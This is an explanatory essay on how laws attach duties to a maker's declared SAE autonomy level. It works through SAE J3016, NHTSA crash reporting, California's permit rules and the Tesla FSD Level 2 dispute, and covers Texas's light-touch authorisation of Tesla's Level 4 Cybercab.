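# Regulating by declared autonomy level, and what happens when the level is wrong

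## What an autonomy level is and how a law comes to depend on it

An autonomy level is a label, usually a number on a short scale, for how a machine and the people around it divide a task. Engineers drew up the first scales to compare designs. Regulators later adopted them to decide which machines need a permit, which crashes a company must report and who is responsible for a traffic offence. In many of these schemes, the company that builds the system also declares its level. A legal duty then depends on the company's own description of its product, which can be wrong from the start or go out of date as people use the product.

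### The ten steps of 1978

Writers usually trace the idea of autonomy levels to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In the scale's best-known, condensed wording, the human does everything at step 1. At steps 2 to 4 the computer offers a complete set of options, then a few, then one. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at step 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. From step 7 the computer acts without waiting, and the steps differ only in what it tells the human afterwards. It reports everything at step 7, answers on request at step 8, reports whatever it selects at step 9, and reports nothing at step 10.

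Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that the scale was originally a three-page table of design options and applied only to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it to whole jobs, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected. His later version, in *Automation as alien* (2014), has nine steps instead of ten.

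Stretching the scale causes a problem, because a machine's level depends on the size of the task. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the robot cars in the Urban Challenge, a race run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The cars were fully autonomous at the task they were built for, which was to cover a set course unaided, but they could not go to a shop and fetch groceries. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, raises a different objection, that a single line from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and also gives the surgeon finer control.

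So a scale that laws rely on has to define the task first. SAE International, an association of engineers, defined the driving task in its standard J3016.

### SAE Levels 0 to 5

J3016 first appeared in 2014. US regulators cite the 2021 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. Three questions are almost enough to place any system on the J3016 scale.

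An autonomy level depends partly on who performs the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The task does not include choosing a destination or a departure time.

Fallback is the response when the automation fails or is about to leave the conditions it was built for. Either a person or the system must handle it, by continuing to drive or by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop.

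A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for, such as road type, weather, speed, time of day or geographic area.

| SAE Level | Name | Dynamic driving task | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver, while the system either steers or controls speed | Driver | Limited |
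| 2 | Partial driving automation | System steers and controls speed; driver watches the road and supervises | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE International calls a system at SAE Levels 3 to 5 an "automated driving system", and most legal distinctions fall between Levels 2 and 3. Emergency braking and similar features have no level of their own because they do not take over any part of the driving on a sustained basis.

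SAE International warns against reading the level numbers as a ranking. A higher level does not mean a better or more advanced system. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at SAE Level 4 for decades, since little can get in their way. An SAE Level 3 system that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer. The operational design domain matters as much as the level here, and a law based only on the level will rank the airport shuttle above the Level 3 system.

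A level applies to a feature, not to a whole car. The same car may have cruise control at SAE Level 1, highway assistance at SAE Level 2 and automated valet parking at SAE Level 4, and the driver can switch between them in a single trip. "An SAE Level 4 car" is shorthand for a car with an SAE Level 4 feature engaged.

### Three systems, worked through

The first example is a car with adaptive cruise control and lane centring. The cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front, and alone it would be SAE Level 1. Lane centring adds steering, so the system controls both speed and steering at once. Its domain might be highways at higher speeds. The system can recognise only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to notice the rest and step in without waiting for a warning. The driver therefore still performs part of the dynamic driving task and all of the fallback, so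 the system is SAE Level 2 however smoothly the car drives.

The next example is a traffic-jam system for motorways. In dense, slow traffic it does all of the driving, including watching the road. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise, so the system is above SAE Level 2. If a crash blocks the lanes ahead and the system cannot find a way round, it alerts the driver and keeps driving for at least several seconds so that the driver can take over. This reliance on a person as the fallback makes it SAE Level 3. Some such systems can pull onto the hard shoulder by themselves when there is one. SAE International does not allow half-levels, so these systems are still SAE Level 3, because SAE Level 4 requires the system to reach a safe stop whenever the need arises.

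The driverless taxi limited to one city is SAE Level 4. Its system performs the whole dynamic driving task and also handles the fallback. If a component fails, the taxi switches on its hazard lights, moves to the roadside, parks and calls for help, while the people inside remain passengers throughout. It is not SAE Level 5 because its domain is limited to the city.

Many such taxi services could have staff watching from a control room, and the taxi's level depends on what those staff do. If a remote employee suggests a route around roadworks and the taxi drives it, the level doesn't change. If the taxi sometimes relies on a remote employee to perform the fallback, SAE International classes the feature as SAE Level 3, though a pedestrian would see no difference between the two taxis.

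### How the description becomes a trigger

SAE International describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal", and use of the standard is voluntary. But it also lists settling the scope of laws and regulations among the standard's purposes. To give the levels legal effect, a rule-maker needs only to adopt the definitions and attach a duty to levels above or below a cutoff.

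The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, uses the SAE levels in its crash-reporting order. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), each level "means the same as and is coterminous with" the definition in the 2021 edition of J3016. For systems at Level 2 or higher, companies must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The duty applies if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

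At SAE Level 3 and above, the company must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing. It must file monthly reports on lesser crashes with property damage above $1,000, and on some below that sum. The order does not cover systems at SAE Levels 0 and 1. A company that fails to file a report required for its system's level faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

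California uses the boundary between SAE Levels 2 and 3 to decide which vehicles need a permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules the state adopted in April 2026. According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a maker must test first with a driver in the vehicle, then without one, and only then deploy commercially. A light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles before driverless commercial service, and a heavy one needs a million.

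Insurance and liability rules can use the same dividing line. Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code requires a maker to show $5 million in insurance, a bond or self-insurance before it tests autonomous vehicles. Police in the state can now cite the company for a moving violation, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. Civil law separately determines who compensates an injured person.

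| Duty | Where it switches on | What the company faces |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | California, from SAE Level 3 | Staged testing and state approval before commercial use |
| Crash reporting | United States, from SAE Level 2, with more kinds of crash from SAE Level 3 | Reports within five days or monthly |
| Insurance | California, from SAE Level 3 | Proof of $5 million in cover before testing |
| Liability for traffic offences | California, from SAE Level 3 | Police citations addressed to the company |

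A threshold can also remove duties. In June 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. This would give a company that wants to sell a car without pedals a reason to declare a high level, whereas permit requirements encourage companies to declare a low one.

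### Who puts the number on the system

A declared level is the level that the maker states. Under J3016, the maker chooses the level because it expresses design intent, meaning what the maker intends the finished feature to do. Applicants in European aviation likewise begin by classifying their own AI systems. This arrangement makes sense because the maker knows the design, development history and test results better than anyone else, but the maker also has the most to gain from declaring a level that suits it.

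A regulator assigns a level when its own judgement or definition overrides the maker's label. NHTSA partly does this in its order, which counts a prototype as an automated driving system if its mature form is meant to be one, even if a safety driver is inside. So a company testing a future robotaxi cannot report it as SAE Level 2 just because an employee is at the wheel.

Outsiders such as researchers, journalists and lawyers can only infer a level from the way a car behaves, its manual or its advertising. They usually have less at stake than the maker, but their evidence is much weaker. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, and the two taxis with different control rooms illustrate why. An inferred level may be good grounds for an investigation, but it is a weak basis for a fine.

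### Under-declaration, over-declaration and drift

Under-declaration means declaring a lower level than the system's design or use warrants, which usually lets the declarer avoid duties. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a "level two loophole" in Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*. A company tests technology meant for SAE Levels 3 to 5 on public roads, has a human driver supervise it from the driver's seat, and says the vehicle is therefore only SAE Level 2. SAE International rejects that reasoning for an SAE Level 4 design, but a regulator still has to notice and object.

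Over-declaration means declaring or advertising a higher level than the system can sustain. NHTSA found that, under earlier versions of its order, companies had reported crashes as involving automated driving systems when the cars had SAE Level 2 systems. It also found reports with the opposite mistake. The over-declared reports look more like confusion than strategy, since a company that declares the higher level has to report more and gains no obvious benefit. They still put crashes in the wrong category in the national data.

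Drift occurs when users' habits, settings or software updates change the level at which a system works in practice while its declared level stays the same. Suppose the driver with the traffic-jam system falls asleep. He is now treating an SAE Level 3 system as if it were SAE Level 4, and nobody is available for the fallback. Under J3016, the feature is still SAE Level 3 and the sleeping driver is still responsible for taking over. This is a coherent description of the design, but a regulator can learn little from it about how safe the road is.

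### Four questions for any such rule

Rules built on levels differ a good deal from one industry to another, and four questions bring out the differences that matter.

1. Who sets the level? It may be the maker, the regulator or, in practice, whoever fills in the form.
2. What property does the level describe? J3016 describes the intended split of roles between driver and system. Other schemes could describe how authority is divided, what the user does, or how well the system performs, and the same product might score differently on each.
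3. Who checks it, and when? A permit office can examine a claim before the vehicle carries a passenger. An agency that relies on crash reports may discover a wrong label only after a collision.
4. What happens when use changes? California requires a maker to seek a permit modification if it alters the automation level, one of seven changes that, as Covington explains, have this effect. The duty starts with something the manufacturer does, so a driver who gradually stops watching the road does not set it off.

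## California and Tesla: a system declared as SAE Level 2

In 2016 Uber tested cars that it called self-driving on California's roads without the permit that the state requires for autonomous vehicles. California's law covers technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Each Uber test car had a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over. Uber argued that the law did not apply because its cars still needed this monitoring.

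The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2021), in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, explains that this is wrong because the same law provides for testing with a driver in the seat. If the driver's presence took a car outside the law, that provision would apply to no car. Smith suggests that an unfinished system has the capability to drive without a human, but not to do so safely, which is why the human is there. He compares it, loosely, to a child who can drive a car but perhaps not safely.

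The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, later tightened its wording. Its *Statement of Reasons for Modified Regulatory Text* defines a test vehicle as one that performs the dynamic driving task but "requires a human test driver to continuously supervise" how it does so. This definition covers a company whose own staff supervise its prototypes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a harder case because the people supervising it are customers making their own trips.

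### Why the maker's plan fixes the level

Section 8.2 of SAE International's J3016 covers supervised test cars, under a heading that describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured". The design intent for the production version determines the level, so the prototype of a driverless car is already SAE Level 4, even with an employee ready to take the wheel.

A feature's SAE level does not depend on how well it performs. SAE International gives the example of an SAE Level 5 feature that remains SAE Level 5 when it comes to a road it cannot handle. By the same logic, a feature that drives for a year without a mistake is still SAE Level 2 if its maker designed it for a driver to supervise.

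Because the level depends on what the maker intends, the maker's statement carries unusual weight. Anyone who doubts a car's stated top speed can measure it, but to dispute a declared level they have to show that the company's intentions differ from what it says. A company could even change a feature's level by changing its plans, without changing the software.

Under the rule, outsiders can still find evidence of a company's plans in its manuals, sales pages and public statements. But J3016 has no procedure for deciding which of these counts when they conflict. Assigning an intermediate level isn't an option either, because each feature has exactly one level.

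Koopman (2021), in *Is Tesla Full Self Driving Level 2, or Level 4?*, argues that a company is either selling an SAE Level 2 feature or testing an SAE Level 4 one. The two need different safety arguments. An SAE Level 4 test relies on a skilled safety driver, for whom a separate standard, SAE J3018, gives guidance. An SAE Level 2 product has to be acceptably safe with ordinary drivers, including those who grow complacent. Koopman leaves open whether regulators should use J3016 at all, and he would prefer categories based on the driver's responsibilities. But he argues that a regulator who adopts J3016 has to follow it, including section 8.2.

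### What California's rules cover, before and after 2026

The California DMV's older deployment rules defined an autonomous vehicle by its capability, as one able to perform the dynamic driving task without a person's active control or monitoring. They expressly excluded driver-assistance systems that could not do this. The old testing rules, which the California DMV (2025) printed alongside its proposed replacements, still covered supervised prototypes, since they defined "autonomous mode" as driving by the technology "with or without a natural person actively supervising".

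The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which the state adopted in April 2026, keeps the boundary between SAE Levels 2 and 3 but changes how the DMV can decide which side a car falls on.

| Question | Earlier rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is SAE Level 2 driver assistance covered? | No, by an express exclusion | No, because the definition reaches only SAE Levels 3 to 5 |
| Does a supervising driver take a test car outside the rules? | No | No, and the definition of a test vehicle now makes this explicit |
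| What makes a vehicle autonomous? | Its capability | Its capability, or a design "with the goal" of reaching SAE Levels 3 to 5 |
| What evidence may the DMV use? | No express provision | Any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media sources |

The reference to a goal brings the regulation much closer to section 8.2. The edition of J3016 that a rule cites also matters. Smith noted in 2021 that the edition cited in the DMV's regulations lacked the sentence about supervised test vehicles, which SAE International added later. The 2026 rules cite the April 2021 edition, which includes that sentence.

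The wording still leaves room for dispute. The definition proposed in California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) covered a vehicle "capable or designed with the goal of" driving without human control or monitoring. In the final version, one sentence requires the vehicle to be capable of this, and the goal appears only in the next sentence, on SAE levels. A company could argue, much as Uber did, that a car that isn't yet capable falls outside the definition whatever its goal. I think the DMV would have the stronger argument, since the reference to a goal would otherwise have no effect, but a court might have to decide.

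The list of evidence is probably the more useful change. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department added the examples to make clear what it might rely on. The DMV no longer has to treat a manufacturer's letter as the main evidence of what it is building. The rules allow the department to look beyond the letter but don't require it to.

### What Tesla told the DMV

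In 2020, Tesla began giving a small group of drivers a beta version of FSD, an unfinished release for testing. In a letter to the DMV dated 20 November that year, it described limits that "firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability". In a second letter, dated 14 December, it described the planned final release to the public as SAE Level 2. Tesla also committed to seeking permits if it developed features at SAE Level 3 or higher.

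Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling the public to expect SAE Level 5 by the end of 2021. The DMV asked Tesla about this in a call on 9 March 2021, and the California DMV (2021) later released its notes under the state's public records law. At the time, the pilot had 824 vehicles, 71 of them driven by people who did not work for Tesla, and Tesla planned to roughly double the number of vehicles within days. The DMV asked CJ Moore for an engineer's view, and Moore replied that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at SAE Level 2. Moore said that to reach a higher level, the system would have to drive something like one or two million miles for each time a driver had to step in.

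That may well have been an honest account of the software, but it does not determine the feature's level under J3016. A million miles between interventions is a performance target, and under section 8.2 no performance target changes a feature's level. The level depends on whether Tesla meant the finished feature to work without a supervising driver, and the call revealed little about that beyond the remark that Musk was extrapolating from rates of improvement.

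The DMV's follow-up letter of 21 April 2021 recorded Tesla's position that the feature "is currently" SAE Level 2, "notwithstanding other public messaging". The department knew that Tesla's engineers and its chief executive described the feature differently, and for the time being it accepted the engineers' description. But it pressed Tesla to explain the feature's limits clearly to customers, warning that misunderstanding them could have tragic consequences.

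By January 2022, the DMV was "revisiting" its opinion that FSD beta fell outside its rules, according to Hawkins, transportation editor at The Verge. Tesla later demonstrated the system at the DMV's headquarters with three outside consultants present. CarExpert reports that Tesla had first tried to exclude the consultants on the ground that they had publicly criticised the company. Tesla's objection is understandable, because the regulator's choice of advisers matters a good deal when a declared level depends on intent.

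### The argument that FSD beta was SAE Level 4

Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argued that Tesla's Level 2 declaration was wrong. William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman is the safety specialist who described the "level two loophole". Their shorter version, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021), is based on Tesla's own statements. Their argument about the level has five premises.

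1. Production design intent fixes the level, in test vehicles as well as finished ones.
2. Tesla had published its design intent. Its website described a system "designed to be able to conduct short and long distance trips" with no action by the person in the driver's seat.
3. That description matches SAE Level 4. Driving whole trips is sustained performance of the dynamic driving task. "Almost all circumstances", another phrase from the website, is a broad but limited operational design domain. And if the person in the seat need do nothing, the system must also handle the fallback.
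4. The drivers' supervision did not lower the level, because they were test drivers. Tesla called them beta testers and selected who could take part.
5. If Tesla did expect owners of the finished product to handle the fallback, the feature would be SAE Level 3, which California regulates as well.

Under California law, only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or "designees" may drive in a test, and designees drive the manufacturer's vehicles, whereas Tesla's customers were driving their own. Widen and Koopman therefore conclude that the beta wasn't legally a test, even though Tesla held a permit to test with a driver. Under the definition reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, driving by members of the public outside those three groups counts as "deployment", which needs a separate permit that Tesla apparently did not have.

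Most of these steps are hard to fault if one accepts J3016. The fallback point in the fifth premise is especially useful because the legal conclusion then holds even if the exact level is wrong. But some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Widen and Koopman cite videos of drivers using the beta as though they were checking an SAE Level 4 system. Under section 8.2, how people use a feature doesn't change its level, so the videos are at best indirect evidence of what Tesla intended.

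They also say they found no unambiguous claim by Tesla that the beta itself was SAE Level 2. They read the phrase about SAE Level 2 capability as describing where Tesla's path to SAE Level 4 started. This reading seems strained, and the DMV's record of the March call is evidence against it. But the same record supports their broader complaint, since Tesla's assurances were about what the system could do at the time.

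The premise about published intent is the easiest to dispute. Tesla's website also stated that unsupervised use would depend on much greater reliability and on regulatory approval. This could mean that Tesla planned to finish the feature already in customers' cars, or that it planned a later feature that would run on the same hardware. J3016 allows the second possibility, since one car can have several features at different levels that share most of their components. But Tesla also promised to upgrade customers' cars continuously as the new abilities arrived. This supports Widen and Koopman, because it is difficult to tell where one feature ends and another begins in a series of updates.

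### Smith's two levels, and the premise that decides the dispute

Smith reaches a similar practical conclusion without calling Tesla's declaration false. He distinguishes a system's functional level, which the developer assumes it can achieve now, from its aspirational level, which the developer hopes it will eventually achieve. FSD beta was functionally SAE Level 2, so Tesla's letter was right "to a point", but FSD's aspirational level was that of an automated driving system. Smith argues that California's testing rules exist for systems with this gap between functional and aspirational levels, so they applied to FSD.

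His view of Tesla had changed. In 2016 he had put Uber and Tesla's older Autopilot on different sides of an admittedly blurry line. Uber called its cars self-driving and ran them to develop the technology. Tesla did not use the term, and its cars were on the road mainly because their owners wanted to get somewhere. By 2021 Tesla was calling a feature "full self-driving", and Musk had said the beta was public because Tesla could not test every hardware configuration in-house. Tesla also told the beta drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately, which is close to what California requires of a test driver.

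Smith disagrees with Widen and Koopman about whether "SAE Level 2" was an acceptable description at all. Under J3016 it wasn't, if Tesla intended the feature to become driverless, because the standard recognises one level per feature and has no separate functional level. Smith's vocabulary departs from the standard, but a regulator may find it more practical. It lets the DMV accept what a company's engineers report about the present system and still require a permit because of what the system is meant to become.

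They also disagree about whether Tesla's customers could be test drivers under the statute, which allows for "other persons designated by the manufacturer". Smith treats the beta drivers as people Tesla had designated, so Tesla should have followed the testing rules. Widen and Koopman hold that the customers could not be designees, so Tesla had gone past testing and deployed the system without permission. On Smith's view Tesla could bring its testing into line with the rules, whereas on Widen and Koopman's it would have to stop deployment or obtain a permit.

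Both arguments depend on the premise that FSD beta was an early version of a feature Tesla meant to make driverless. Without it, Widen and Koopman can't show SAE Level 4 design intent, and Smith can't show an aspirational level above SAE Level 2. In 2021 the premise looked strong to me, given the name, the word "beta" and Tesla's description of its own design. It is less clear now that Tesla sells FSD (Supervised) as a monthly subscription and has declared SAE Level 4 for a different vehicle, the Cybercab, in Texas. Both facts make it easier to present supervised FSD as a product in its own right. The DMV now has a rule that takes goals into account, but this feature's goal has become harder to establish.

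### The marketing case

The DMV eventually acted against Tesla under the state's ban on misleading advertising, which it enforced through the licences that Tesla needs to make and sell cars. It did not reclassify FSD or order the company to obtain a testing or deployment permit.

Teslarati reported that an earlier DMV draft rule would have applied the Vehicle Code's truth-in-advertising provisions to the terms "self-driving" and "auto-pilot" when a car still needed a driver's attention. SAE International advises against using several terms, including "self-driving."

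In November 2023 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers through the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to the statement that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla responded that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had waited too long to act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The company also claimed First Amendment protection for its speech.

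An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found against Tesla. The judge said the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026), and proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. On 16 December the department adopted the findings but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days.

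On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so neither suspension would take effect (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Widen and Koopman took the sentence about trips with no action required as evidence of SAE Level 4 design intent, which would put FSD under the permit rules. The DMV took almost the same words as a false claim about cars that "cannot now" operate as autonomous vehicles. These positions are compatible, because a company can sincerely intend to build a driverless car and still mislead buyers about the one it is selling. But the marketing case was about what the cars could do, and it did not settle the question of design intent, which section 8.2 makes decisive. The decision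 therefore does not prove that FSD was correctly declared.

Tesla still sued to overturn the ruling. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that the company argues the DMV produced no evidence that Californian buyers were actually confused. Tesla adds that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that they need supervision. This is a reasonable point about the disclosures, but relying on the warnings suggests that the name needed correcting.

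In October 2026 a federal appeals court set back private claims against Tesla by throwing out an order that had let Californian customers sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes the decision to a lack of proof that all the customers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling concerns how customers may sue, not whether the statement was true.

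### A new name in Europe

European regulators had more leverage because the argument over the name took place while Tesla was still seeking approval. Dutch regulators approved FSD in April 2026, in a more restrictive version than the American one, and stressed that a car with it "is not self-driving". Germany's transport ministry wanted FSD approved across the European Union. TechRadar's *Germany has no problem with Tesla's Full Self-Driving technology* reports that the ministry accepted driving at up to 10% over the speed limit to keep traffic flowing but objected to the name.

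Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, Jörg Schock reports in *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“* (2026). On 8 October, Tesla replaced it with "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. Germany had secured the change and promised in return to support quick approval, according to 24matins' *Tesla : un changement de nom pour accélérer l'arrivée de la conduite assistée* (2026). Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American website.

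Nobody has confirmed any change to the software. FSD was still not approved in Germany at the time of the renaming, and Schock said a European vote could come in December at the earliest. The new name fits an SAE Level 2 declaration much better than the old one did. It may also make it harder to argue from design intent in future, since the product's name was one of the few public signs of what Tesla was aiming for. A regulator that corrects misleading advertising can remove evidence that another regulator would want when checking the level.

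### When under-declaration pays

Suppose a company knows that its system belongs at a higher level than the one it plans to declare. Let C be the cost it saves by declaring the lower level, p the chance that the regulator detects this and acts, and F the penalty. Ignoring everything else, under-declaration pays when

C > p × F

The figures in the calculations below are invented, except for Tesla's monthly price for FSD. Suppose compliance costs $30 million, the penalty is $100 million and the chance of detection is 20%. The expected penalty is then $20 million, so a company saves $10 million on average by misdeclaring its system. It breaks even at a detection chance of 30%, which is the compliance cost (C) divided by the penalty (F). If the power to use media reports and demonstrations raised the chance of detection to 40%, the expected penalty would be $40 million and an honest declaration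 would be cheaper.

This assumes that the company keeps its savings even after the regulator acts. If it must then pay for compliance after all, it keeps C only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes

(1 − p) × C > p × F

With the same figures and a 20% chance of detection, under-declaration has an expected gain of $24 million and an expected loss of $20 million. It still pays, but only by $4 million, and the break-even chance of detection falls to about 23%.

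The largest part of C is probably revenue lost to delay, because a company that has to finish testing first cannot sell the feature to the public in the meantime. The application fee for a Californian driverless testing permit is only $3,600, as the California DMV notes in its reasons for the new rules. Tesla charges $99 a month for FSD. If it had 100,000 subscribers in California (an invented figure), a year's delay would lose it about $119 million in revenue. Treating all of that as profit, for simplicity, and adding it to the $30 million makes C $149 million. In the simpler inequality, the company then gains even if detection is certain, because the penalty is only $100 million. Better detection alone can't fix this, so the penalty has to grow with the revenue or the regulator has to stop sales early.

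A penalty is weaker still if the company can avoid it after being caught. In the marketing case, Tesla had 60 days to change its wording and avoided suspension by doing so. If a regulator handled under-declaration the same way, F would be little more than legal fees and the cost of a late application.

Lawsuits after crashes can add to the cost. heise mentions a $243 million judgment against Tesla, which was held partly liable for a fatal crash with Enhanced Autopilot engaged. But a company can face such a judgment whatever level it declares, so F should include only the extra liability from a wrong declaration.

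None of this is evidence about Tesla's motives. The calculation applies only to a company that knows its declared level is too low, and whether Tesla ever knew this about FSD depends on the disputed premise about design intent. A regulator has reason to care about the incentive either way, because it cannot easily tell a company that has made this calculation from one that sincerely regards its product as driver assistance.

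## Texas and the Cybercab: a company declares SAE Level 4

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Nobody inside can supervise it or take over, so Tesla could not declare it SAE Level 2 or SAE Level 3 and had to choose a level at which the system does all the driving. Texas requires very little to support such a declaration. The first Cybercabs entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, federal regulators opened an audit into whether a car with no brake pedal can meet the safety standards for cars, which is a separate question from its declared level.

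### What an operator has to state

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, requires a business to obtain state authorisation before it carries passengers or goods in vehicles without a human driver. The law covers vehicles "capable of being operated with Level 4 automation or Level 5 automation" and takes both definitions from the April 2021 edition of J3016. The threshold is therefore one level higher than California's. The applicant, or the maker of the vehicle or driving system, must state in writing that each vehicle

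1. can obey the state's traffic laws,
2. has a recording device,
3. has an automated driving system that complies with federal law, including the federal safety standards,
4. can reach a stable stop if the driving system fails,
5. has a Texas title and registration, and
6. carries the required liability cover.

The company must also certify that it has given the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The plan explains how to reach the company's support staff, tow the vehicle and tell whether the automation is engaged.

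The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) sets out the application form. Apart from the statements, an operator provides contact details and each vehicle's identification number, year, make and model, but no test results, mileage or safety analysis. The city of Dallas wanted the department to require crash histories, and Austin wanted it to require each vehicle's SAE level. The department replied that the legislature had given it no authority to require either.

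The law depends on a vehicle's SAE level, but companies don't have to state the level on the form. They declare it only by implication, when they sign a statement about "automated motor vehicles", a term the law uses only for SAE Levels 4 and 5.

The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but operators did not have to comply until 90 days after the state's detailed rules came into force. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* confirms that the compliance date is 28 May 2026.

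### What the state checks, and how it can stop a vehicle

TxDMV checks that the application is complete. If it is, the department "shall approve" it under the law. The authorisation is free and does not expire.

The company then has 30 days to report any change to the material information it filed, including when it adds a vehicle. Austin also asked for reports when an operator removes the driver's controls, raises the vehicles' speed or substantially changes the operational design domain. TxDMV said it could not require these reports either, unless the change affected one of the signed statements or the emergency plan.

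The department can suspend an authorisation immediately if the company fails to update its documents or ignores a request for current ones. It must lift the suspension as soon as the documents arrive.

Suspension for danger is much slower. The department must first determine that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It then sends the company its evidence and allows a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the company does not certify a fix, the department can suspend the authorisation or restrict the vehicle. The company has ten days to ask for a review, the department has ten more to complete it, and the suspension starts only after that. If the department allowed 30 days for the repair (an invented figure), the vehicle could stay on the road for 50 days after the first notice. The company can then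 request a hearing, and if the state does not hold one within 60 days of the final decision, the authorisation is automatically reinstated.

Neither procedure lists a wrong SAE level as a ground for suspension. Operating driverless vehicles commercially without any authorisation is a criminal offence, and each day is a separate offence, but a company that has filed the required statements does not commit it.

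### What Tesla declared

According to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026), a TxDMV spokesman said Tesla's robotaxi subsidiary had held an authorisation since 24 May 2026. The Miami Herald reported that the first listing covered 42 Model Ys. The Model Y is an ordinary SUV with a steering wheel and pedals.

Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026) described Tesla's declaration as self-certification at SAE Level 4. That term sounds too formal, because Texas issues no certificate of level. Tesla's clearest statement is in its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, written for emergency crews, which describes the vehicle as having an "SAE Level 4 automated driving system" and as "designed to be capable" of the entire dynamic driving task. This wording fits J3016's design-intent rule well. The plan predates the Cybercab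 service, but when Tesla added Cybercabs to the same authorisation, it implied that they were also at least SAE Level 4.

Tesla needed no approval to add Cybercabs to the list and did not have to tell the department in advance. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the list had 45 Cybercabs in early September and 1,107 by 26 November. Riders had recorded only 518 of them, so the list probably overstates the working fleet.

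### The federal certificate

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. They do not need federal approval for a new model, and NHTSA checks compliance afterwards. This self-certification is separate from the SAE Level 4 declaration in Texas.

| | Texas authorisation | Federal self-certification |
|---|---|---|
| What the company states | Each vehicle meets the six conditions | The vehicle meets all applicable safety standards |
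| SAE level | Implied to be 4 or 5 | Not part of the certificate |
| Check before use | Whether the application is complete | None |
| Check after use begins | Missing documents, or danger of serious injury | Audit of the certificate and the data behind it |

A car that drives itself well could still fail the standards because it lacks a required part, such as a pedal or mirror, and a car with all of those parts could drive itself badly.

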